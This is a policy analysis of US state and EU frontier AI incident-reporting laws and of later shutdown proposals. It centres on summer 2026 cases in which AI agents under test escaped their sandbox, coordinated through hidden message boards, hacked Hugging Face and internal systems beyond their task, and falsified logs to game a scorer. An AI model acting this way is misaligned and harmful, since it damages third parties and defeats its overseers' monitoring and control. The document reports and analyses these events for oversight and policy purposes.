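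The office probably cannot widen the definition of a critical safety incident, because the legislature fixed it in the statute. It is less clear whether the office could collect near misses under another name. The Act allows extra requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency", which is broad enough to support the attempt. But a developer could argue in court that the legislature deliberately left near misses out.

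New rules will also take time because the department must give notice of a proposal and take public comment, as the law firm Davis Polk notes.

Like California, New York can accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own. But a developer using the federal standard would still have to send New York a copy of each report when it sent the original to federal authorities, which California does not require. When Davis Polk reviewed the final Act, no such federal standard existed.

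The office can also recommend changes to the Act in the yearly report it must produce from 2028. The state has described this report as public, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

### Setting up the office

On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Other staff from the department were already working on the law, and the state planned to hire more.

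Registration opened in November, and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to complete it. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Neither step settles what a follow-up report should contain or which of the two triggers determines a deadline.

In September Hochul said that the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch". In late November she said that AI regulation would be a key topic of her State of the State address in January, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*. New York may therefore change the law again within weeks of it taking effect.

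### Proposals for better reporting in New York

In October 2026, the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, responded to New York's new rules with a memo, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Matias and Zhang call the Act an important step but argue that it leaves the state unable to monitor AI agents and open models effectively. They say the Act includes regular audits and limits on deployment, but the final text contains neither. This error makes the law sound stronger than it is, so it does not weaken their criticism.

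They object mainly to the compute threshold, because an agent's danger depends on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it has, and the computing power used to train the model doesn't measure any of these. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The RAISE Act would not require anyone to report such a worm, however much damage it did, if the underlying model took less than 10^26 operations to train.

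Their alternative is harder to apply because a company can count operations much more easily than it can measure autonomy. A law could combine the two approaches, for example by keeping the threshold for published frameworks but requiring incident reports for any agent that causes serious harm.

Matias and Zhang also want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and use a model. A developer that has published a model's weights usually can't see what happens when others run it on their own computers. New York lets members of the public report incidents, which helps a little, but businesses that run the models have no duty to report. The office can also choose whether to review public reports.

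Their concern about evidence is harder for legislators to fix. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, and Matias and Zhang argue that this gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They think scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. Investigators would therefore be unwise to rely on a model's explanation of an incident, and would want logs the model could not alter.

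The office could adopt two of their proposals. It could write standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows, because no accepted standards exist. It could also make reporting less burdensome and set strict rules for disclosing conflicts of interest, since the Act gives some people a reason to avoid reporting. Common standards would be especially useful once three states start collecting reports about the same few companies.

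Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York could send confidential AI safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use to exchange information. The RAISE Act already lets the office pass incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use to other government bodies. The summaries may be more valuable than the incident reports, because developers often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The main difficulty is confidentiality, since New York can exempt a report from its own public-records law but not from the law of another state that holds a copy.

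### Illinois and the first required audits

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also stops cities and counties from regulating AI.

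Illinois has the clearest trigger of the three states. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (2026). The report goes to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. An emergency agency can respond quickly, but companies may be more guarded about what they write because the state's chief lawyer receives the same report.

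Large developers must also send the emergency agency regular summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Unlike New York's law, this one gives employees confidential ways to raise safety concerns and protects them from retaliation.

Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the annual audits begin on January 1, 2028. An independent auditor must examine whether a large developer has substantially complied with the Act. Skadden writes that if it has not, the auditor must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This presumably rules out owning shares but allows the developer to pay the auditor, as companies do for financial audits.

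Skadden and Crowell & Moring disagree about how much of the audit report the public will see. Skadden writes that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it, and send it to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. Crowell & Moring writes that the developer must publish only a "high-level summary" and give officials the report on request. Outsiders could learn much more from an explanation of each deviation than from a summary stating only that the developer substantially complied.

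An audit of this kind could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's missing safeguards were a deviation from its framework. But the audit mainly tests whether a company follows its framework, so a developer with a weak one could pass every year.

Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditors of frontier AI have much less guidance than accountants, who have long had detailed standards, so early audits may differ a lot in depth. Developers will choose their own auditors, and until stronger standards exist, a developer that wants an easy audit may be able to find one.

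### The three state laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue for the strictest duties | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Who must report incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Closely follows the other two |
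| Trigger | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

California can fine a large developer that fails to report at most $1 million per violation. New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that fails to report one incident in each state would face separate claims, because each state enforces its own law.

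Most large developers will probably write one procedure for all three states, based on the shortest deadline. California may then receive many reports well before its 15-day deadline, although SB 53 does not require this.

### How the trigger changes the deadline

Suppose a developer notices at noon on March 1, 2027 that one of its AI agents is running on a server outside the company's network, although nobody sent it there. At noon on March 2, a hospital calls because software from that server has locked its staff out of patient records, and the delay has injured a patient. The developer now has good reason to believe that it lost control of a model and that someone was hurt. Its engineers review the logs, and at noon on March 7 the company formally determines that a critical safety incident has occurred.

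| Law and trigger | Start of the period | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, reasonable belief | March 2 | March 5 |
| New York, reasonable belief | March 2 | March 5 |
| New York, determination | March 7 | March 10 |
| California, if the call counts as discovery | March 2 | March 17 |
| California, if only the determination counts as discovery | March 7 | March 22 |

If the hospital is still locked out on March 2 and other patients are in imminent danger, California and New York also require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The developer must still send the later report to the state office.

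The "or" in New York's law leaves two possible deadlines, and a cautious company would use the earlier one, March 5. If companies could always choose the later date, the reasonable-belief trigger would matter only when a company never reached a determination. Lawmakers fought to keep that trigger, which suggests they wanted it to apply more widely. A court could still allow the later date, so the office would help companies by settling the question in a rule.

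In this example, changing the trigger from determination to reasonable belief brings the report forward by five days. Cutting the limit from 72 hours to 24 while keeping the determination trigger would bring it forward by only two days.

The gap grows if the investigation takes longer. If the engineers had taken until March 31, a 72-hour limit that ran only from determination would have expired on April 3, while a 15-day limit that ran from reasonable belief would have expired on March 17. The nominally stricter 72-hour rule sets the later deadline whenever a company needs more than 12 days to get from belief to determination.

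A reasonable-belief trigger has its own problem, because someone must later determine when the company knew enough. The New York text refers to "the frontier developer learning facts" but does not specify whether an engineer's knowledge counts or only a manager's. Twitter's Irish subsidiary was fined over a similar internal delay. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring staff to report warning signs internally the same day and by recording when they do.

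The definition of an incident can matter more than the trigger or the number of hours. New York's June 2025 version might have required the developer to report the agent's unexplained presence on an outside server by itself, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and that report would have been due on March 4. If the hospital had restored its records before anyone was hurt, the developer probably would not have had to report the incident in any of the three states.

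## The AI agent breaches of summer 2026 and which laws covered them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human had told them to attack it. OpenAI informed the public and the European Commission, but the California office that receives SB 53 reports concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

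### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of those that looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

The first signs of trouble had come two months earlier. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

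| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then repairs the affected service and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents in the new tests set up another message board |
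| July 11 | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data, as well as credentials for the company's messaging system. OpenAI found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

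OpenAI's alert concerned its own systems. After July 13, the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Investigators looking into that activity found the link to Hugging Face nine days after agents first ran code there.

The warning in late May did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. OpenAI says they did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Twitter's Irish subsidiary had a similar problem with its 2019 data breach.

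### How OpenAI's account changed

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions and that one of the models involved was "pre-release". A week later it added that this model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services.

OpenAI staff described the message boards at a security conference on August 5. On August 26, the company published a 37-page technical report and outside investigators released a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal answers.

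These corrections show the value of a second report, which neither California nor New York requires. They don't suggest that the first statement was dishonest, since a company that speaks a day after discovering an incident will get some things wrong.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They describe their findings and the terms of the investigation in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

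The investigation covered 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the data came from the last seven. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. It did not pay the investigators, but it could redact non-public information from what they published.

They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Once the attack began, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board took part. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat.

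At least 20% of the agents studied showed interest in tampering with their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the examples the investigators saw were small-scale. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had found their answers. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. These details matter for SB 53 because it has a clause on deception.

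The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigation also excluded the message boards used in training since May and the later attack on OpenAI's network. It therefore cannot show whether OpenAI should have acted on the late-May warning. Nathan Calvin of Encode told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job, but that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

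Even so, the three researchers saw far more than Cal OES would get from an SB 53 report. Greenblatt called the access an "excellent precedent", but OpenAI gave it voluntarily and could have limited it further.

### The Anthropic, Meta and German website incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. At the end of July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

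Anthropic's models reached the internet without escaping, because an outside company running the tests had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no access. The real organisations had names very similar to those of the fictional targets. Anthropic's witness at a California hearing said the models had believed they were still inside the exercise, but also that Claude had realised it had internet access. One of the models involved was not a frontier model.

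Meta also disclosed that its AI had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Less is public about that case.

In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident before. According to PYMNTS, the company said that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. That is a fair description of industry practice, but it also shows the weakness of relying on companies to volunteer information. OpenAI had published a good deal about the Hugging Face breach, which the victim had already made public, but nothing about the wiki.

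### The deadlines that would have applied

The table counts from July 20, when OpenAI connected the attack to its agents. It also assumes that each law's definition of an incident covered the breach, which is difficult to establish.

| Law | Status in July 2026 | Latest date for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | August 4 |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | In force, but the Commission could not yet impose fines | July 25 |
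| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | July 23 |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Replaced before it took effect | July 23 |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | Reporting starts in January 2027 | July 23 |

OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21 came before all of these deadlines, but it would have missed them all if what OpenAI knew in late May had been enough to start the reporting periods.

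### SB 53 and the August 10 hearing

On August 10, two California Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told them that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for an SB 53 report, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Snow acknowledged that everything the state knew about the summer's incidents came from voluntary disclosures.

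Snow did not specify which threshold he meant. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, suggested several possibilities, including the computing power used for training and the number of people hurt. Snow most likely meant the threshold of harm for reporting an incident. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to collect reports of all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

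The breach clearly falls outside three of SB 53's four kinds of incident. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was. A catastrophic risk counts only if it causes harm, and the breach fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

That leaves deception, which has three conditions. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) assessed the breach against each condition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found it arguable whether the breach met all three. The investigation published in August changes part of their analysis.

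- **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. The falsified transcripts make this condition easier to meet. OpenAI could reply that the agents wanted to fool a scorer, not its staff, but the scorer was part of OpenAI's own test and the transcripts were OpenAI's records.
- **It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is too broad. ExploitGym measures hacking, and the exception covers only tests meant to provoke the deception itself.
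- **The deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest condition to satisfy, because the breach hurt nobody and cost relatively little. On the other side, SB 53's catastrophic risks include serious cyberattacks that an AI carries out on its own, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. But the alarming part was the break-in, whereas the clause concerns the deception. The falsified entries that investigators saw were small tests that were easy to notice.

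Cal OES's conclusion is therefore defensible but not certain. Snow stated the conclusion 16 days before the evidence about falsified records came out, and the office has not published a clause-by-clause explanation.

Arnold and Llerena's more basic complaint about the clause is that a developer often can't tell whether a model was being deceptive, or whether risk has increased, until it has investigated. The law makes these findings a condition of reporting, even though reports are meant to help officials reach them.

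The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. SB 53 requires four short items in a report, and OpenAI's first public statement contained more. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

She also said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" and noted that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026, which suggests that at least one company now considers itself covered. But the public can't check compliance with the reporting requirements, because incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use are confidential. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether Cal OES had received any incident reports, Snow did not give a number. He said the office was still writing procedures for responding to extreme AI risks,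 seven months after the law took effect.

One injury is enough to meet the bar for loss of control, so Bauer-Kahan slightly overstated it when she described it as 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic and German website incidents did not meet even the one-injury bar.

Anthropic's witness asked whether the compute threshold should be lower, because one of the models in the company's incidents was not a frontier model. SB 53 would not have required a report about that model even if someone had been hurt. OpenAI's witness declined to say whether the breach was a loss of control in the legal sense until the company had finished investigating.

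### The EU AI Act

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before disclosing the breaches publicly. If this is accurate, OpenAI gave notice within about a day of making the connection.

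Herbosch argues that the Act required this notice but may not require one next time. The definition of a serious incident helps explain why. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health, and there was no serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The breach could therefore count as a serious incident only if it seriously harmed property or violated duties that protect fundamental rights.

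The agents obtained some private data. If it included personal data, the intrusion may have infringed data-protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. It is less clear whether breaking into servers counts as serious harm to property when the owner can clean them up and keep using them. An agent that entered a company's network, looked around and left would be hard to fit into either category, even if it had shown the same ability to attack.

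The involvement of a publicly released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also made it easier to apply the Act, whose duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market. Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt. Most of the rest came from the internal prototype. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report, though some lawyers think the Act covers certain unreleased models.

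The Code of Practice partly closes the gap, because its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies whatever kind of harm they cause. Meta has not signed the Code, so a similar break-in by one of its models would be covered only if it met the Act's own definition.

Fortune (2026) reported that around the time the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, it was adding 38 people to the AI Office and had opened a confidential whistleblower channel.

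The takeover of the German wiki may be a better test of the reporting duty. OpenAI has filed an incident report about it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when the report was filed. The takeover happened in the spring, and the Act requires a report "without undue delay". OpenAI would struggle to defend the delay if it knew about the takeover in May and waited until journalists asked, but it would have a much better case if it discovered the takeover only while reviewing old records after the July breach.

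### Whether SB 1047 would have applied

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text provides reasonable support for his view.

The bill applied to models above its thresholds for computing power and cost. The prototype probably qualified, since OpenAI has described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company has not published either figure.

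At least two of the bill's four kinds of event fit the facts. One was a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack a test program, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The other was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, which fairly describes isolated agents reaching the internet and coordinating with each other. Nothing public suggests that the model's weights escaped, and nobody used the model to cause mass casualties.

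Wiener's argument is weaker on the remaining condition. The event also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, which for a cyberattack meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI could have argued that the breach revealed an existing risk without increasing it. A regulator could have answered that hundreds of agents attacking outside systems out of their developer's sight itself increased the risk. The regulator's reading better fits the purpose of an incident report, and a cautious company would probably have filed one.

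The bill might also have applied to the late-May warning, in which case the state would have had about six weeks' notice before the attack. This is less likely, because at that stage OpenAI had seen agents pass messages and reach the internet, which few people would have called a demonstrable step towards mass casualties.

A report on July 23 would have come two days after OpenAI's public statement, so the reporting clause alone would have changed little. The shutdown mandate would not have helped much either. OpenAI could stop the tests and began doing so on July 19, but for the previous eight days it had not known that its agents were on Hugging Face's servers.

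The bill's yearly audits might have done more, because an auditor could have asked whether staff who saw agents break the rules knew whom to tell. Calvin thinks mandatory audits and stronger safety duties could have helped prevent such incidents, though nobody can know whether an auditor would have spotted this weakness. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said after the breach that they did not regret opposing it.

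### New York, Illinois and other US laws

New York's final law defines a critical safety incident in the same way as SB 53. Had it been in force, OpenAI would have had to send four short items to the state's new AI office by July 23 if the deception clause applied, and would have had no duty to report otherwise. Illinois uses the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would probably have required a report. It covered a model acting on its own if the event provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. This test is slightly easier to meet than SB 1047's, since an event can be evidence of a risk without causing it. New York lawmakers removed this language in March 2026, less than four months before the breach. An identical breach in January 2027 could therefore go unreported in all three states.

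*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general US duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people whose personal information was exposed in a breach, but that duty would normally fall on Hugging Face, which held the data, rather than on OpenAI.

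### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, responded to these gaps on September 18 with *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The table lists the brief's recommendations alongside relevant events from the summer.

| Recommendation | What happened in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI staff saw warning signs in late May, and no US law clearly required a report |
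| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face attack came from a test, and the earlier message boards from training |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood could examine only what OpenAI had agreed to |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source | OpenAI made the connection four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
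| Specify which data developers must preserve | OpenAI's repairs in early July cleared the first message board |
| Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | The German case became public through journalists |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI shared lessons with government institutes voluntarily |

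Reports of near misses could easily overwhelm a small state office. METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and it has documented dozens of incidents in which agents clearly went against their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's witness said the company's investigators had to work through billions of agent actions. If every failed attempt to get around a restriction were reportable, officials would probably stop reading the reports.

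The obvious answer is to sort incidents by severity. METR wants companies to log them all and investigate only the most serious in depth. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report less urgent events periodically, in reports they could combine and anonymise, and that the regulator have the power to drop categories once officials understand them. A rule could require a prompt report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to a real system. This would have covered the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three cases without covering every attempt to cheat. Nobody knows how many reports such a rule would produce, so the regulator would need the power to adjust it, which Cal OES doesn't have.

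Legal exposure is harder to deal with. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, California's Attorney General opened an investigation and later sued the company. Another developer might decide to write down as little as possible. Requirements to preserve data and admit outside investigators would add to a company's legal exposure, since both create evidence that a court could use.

GovAI's safe harbours are meant to counter that incentive. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the policy research institute IAPS, similarly suggested protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

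If the protection is too broad, a company could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it quickly. Lawmakers could instead bar courts from using the report but let victims and prosecutors prove the same facts from other records, though companies might not find that reassuring enough. The US aviation system excludes accidents from its protection, and an AI version could protect reports of near misses but not of break-ins.

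Companies also worry about secrecy. Outside investigators would see how unreleased models work, and a detailed account of a breach could help an attacker repeat it. Yet METR and Redwood read the agents' raw reasoning on OpenAI's premises, and they reported publicly that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A law could allow the same kind of redactions but let a regulator, rather than the company, decide which questions the investigators ask.

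Tracing agents also has a technical limit. A developer could attach an identifier to its agents' traffic, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials and routed some activity through an account they had taken over. Traffic sent this way may not carry the identifier. Investigators would then have to match the victim's records against the developer's, which is possible only if the developer has kept its records.

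## New shutdown and reporting measures in California and Washington, autumn 2026

The Hugging Face breach showed that a company could lose track of its AI agents without being clearly required to tell any US authority. Within about ten weeks, California's governor had ordered a study of an emergency shutoff for frontier models, and AI companies had signed voluntary commitments with the White House. By early December, neither California nor Congress had passed a law requiring developers to be able to shut a model down.

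| Measure | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Outside verifiers and auditors of AI | Binding, but the state is still working out the details |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | A study of shutoffs, onsite verifiers and wider incident reporting | Binding on state agencies only |
| California's November recommendations | State shutdown orders, 48-hour incident reports, mandatory testing | Proposed |
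| White House accord | Safety teams, outside auditors, internal controls | Voluntary |
| Practices from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | Readiness for incidents | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal incident reports and shutdown orders, limits on state laws | Proposed, in House committees |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal incident reports and emergency powers | Proposed, published as an outline |
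| Anthropic's draft bill | Court-ordered blocks on dangerous models, limits on state laws | Proposed, under revision |

### OpenAI's request and the verification laws

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, The Next Web reported. The company had just disclosed the Hugging Face breach, though it was not clearly required to. A developer that already discloses such incidents benefits from a law that makes its competitors do the same, so OpenAI may have given up little by making the request.

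In September, Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety risks and recommend fixes. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

The distinction matters because a company can comply with the law even if its model is dangerous. An auditor might pass a company that kept every promise in a weak framework, while a verification organisation could report that the company's model was risky.

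The two laws mostly regulate the people who do the checking. Later the same month, Newsom separately asked whether California should require large developers to use those people.

### What Executive Order N-9-26 asked for

Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on September 18, two years after vetoing a tougher bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order cites AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI.

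The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency three deadlines. By May 1, 2027, it must publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organisations. By December 1, 2027, it must finish the groundwork for regulating auditors. And by November 16, 2026, after consulting Cal OES and national experts, it had to advise the governor on whether at least four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

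- requiring all large frontier developers to host verification organisations in their labs, for periodic audits and evaluations
- requiring independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organisation would check on an ongoing basis
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently reported

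None of this bound developers, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state.

Onsite verifiers could notice problems that never reach a written report. At OpenAI, the late-May warning about its agents never reached the leaders who handled the July outage. A verifier who talked to both those leaders and the people who knew about the warning might have made the connection. But the order mentions only periodic audits, so the verifier might not have been onsite at the right time.

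Verified frameworks could prevent disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because a verifier could point out ambiguous wording before a company relied on it.

The shutoff proposal calls for ongoing checks of the shutdown capability. This requirement is stricter than the one in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which would have had an auditor check the capability once a year. Ongoing checks make sense because developers keep adding copies and products, and a shutoff that worked in January may miss some of them by June. However, a shutoff cannot reach copies outside the developer's control.

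The wider definition of an incident would close the most obvious gap in SB 53, which makes loss of control reportable only if someone is killed or injured. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to keep the requirement limited to frontier models. One of the models in Anthropic's summer incidents was not a frontier model, so if that limit stayed, the wider definition would not fully cover the events that prompted it.

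### The November recommendations

Newsom released the agency's report on November 18. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the four outside experts who had advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford University.

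The recommendations go well beyond the four questions in the order. The table draws on the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and Lost Coast Outpost's more detailed *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

| Subject | SB 53 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large developers write their own frameworks | The state sets baseline standards for all AI developers |
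| Outside testing | Not required | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Ability to shut down | Not required | Developers of large systems demonstrate it |
| Power to order a shutdown | None | The state can order one immediately in an emergency |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Certain employees | Contractors and former employees too |
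| AI that develops AI | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Disclosure of the computing power involved, and state power to cap the practice |

Baseline standards for all developers would address one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. They would also apply to thousands of companies that have never had to follow a frontier AI law, so the state would have to decide the minimum to require of small firms.

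A 48-hour deadline would be the shortest in any of the three state laws, and most large developers would probably apply it everywhere. It should be workable if the first report stays as short as it is now. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it told the public the next day.

The proposed cap concerns recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Some experts think this would make AI systems more dangerous, and people might lose the ability to follow or control the technology's development. A cap would be hard to write because a developer can give most of the research to AI and keep one person to approve the results. Disclosing the computing power used for automated research is a more practical first step, since companies can measure it and officials could see the trend before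 deciding where to set a limit.

### How a state shutdown order would work

Under the recommendations, developers would have to prepare "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and an independent party would verify those protocols. State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost reported that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so the developer would normally get the first chance to act.

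SB 1047 gave no official this power, and the Attorney General would have had to ask a court. The word "immediate" suggests that California officials could now act first and defend the decision afterwards.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, objects that the term requires officials to make a judgement but doesn't specify what evidence they need. It suggests that organisations write down observable warning signs, such as a model acting outside its test environment, deceptive output or unexpected autonomy in research.

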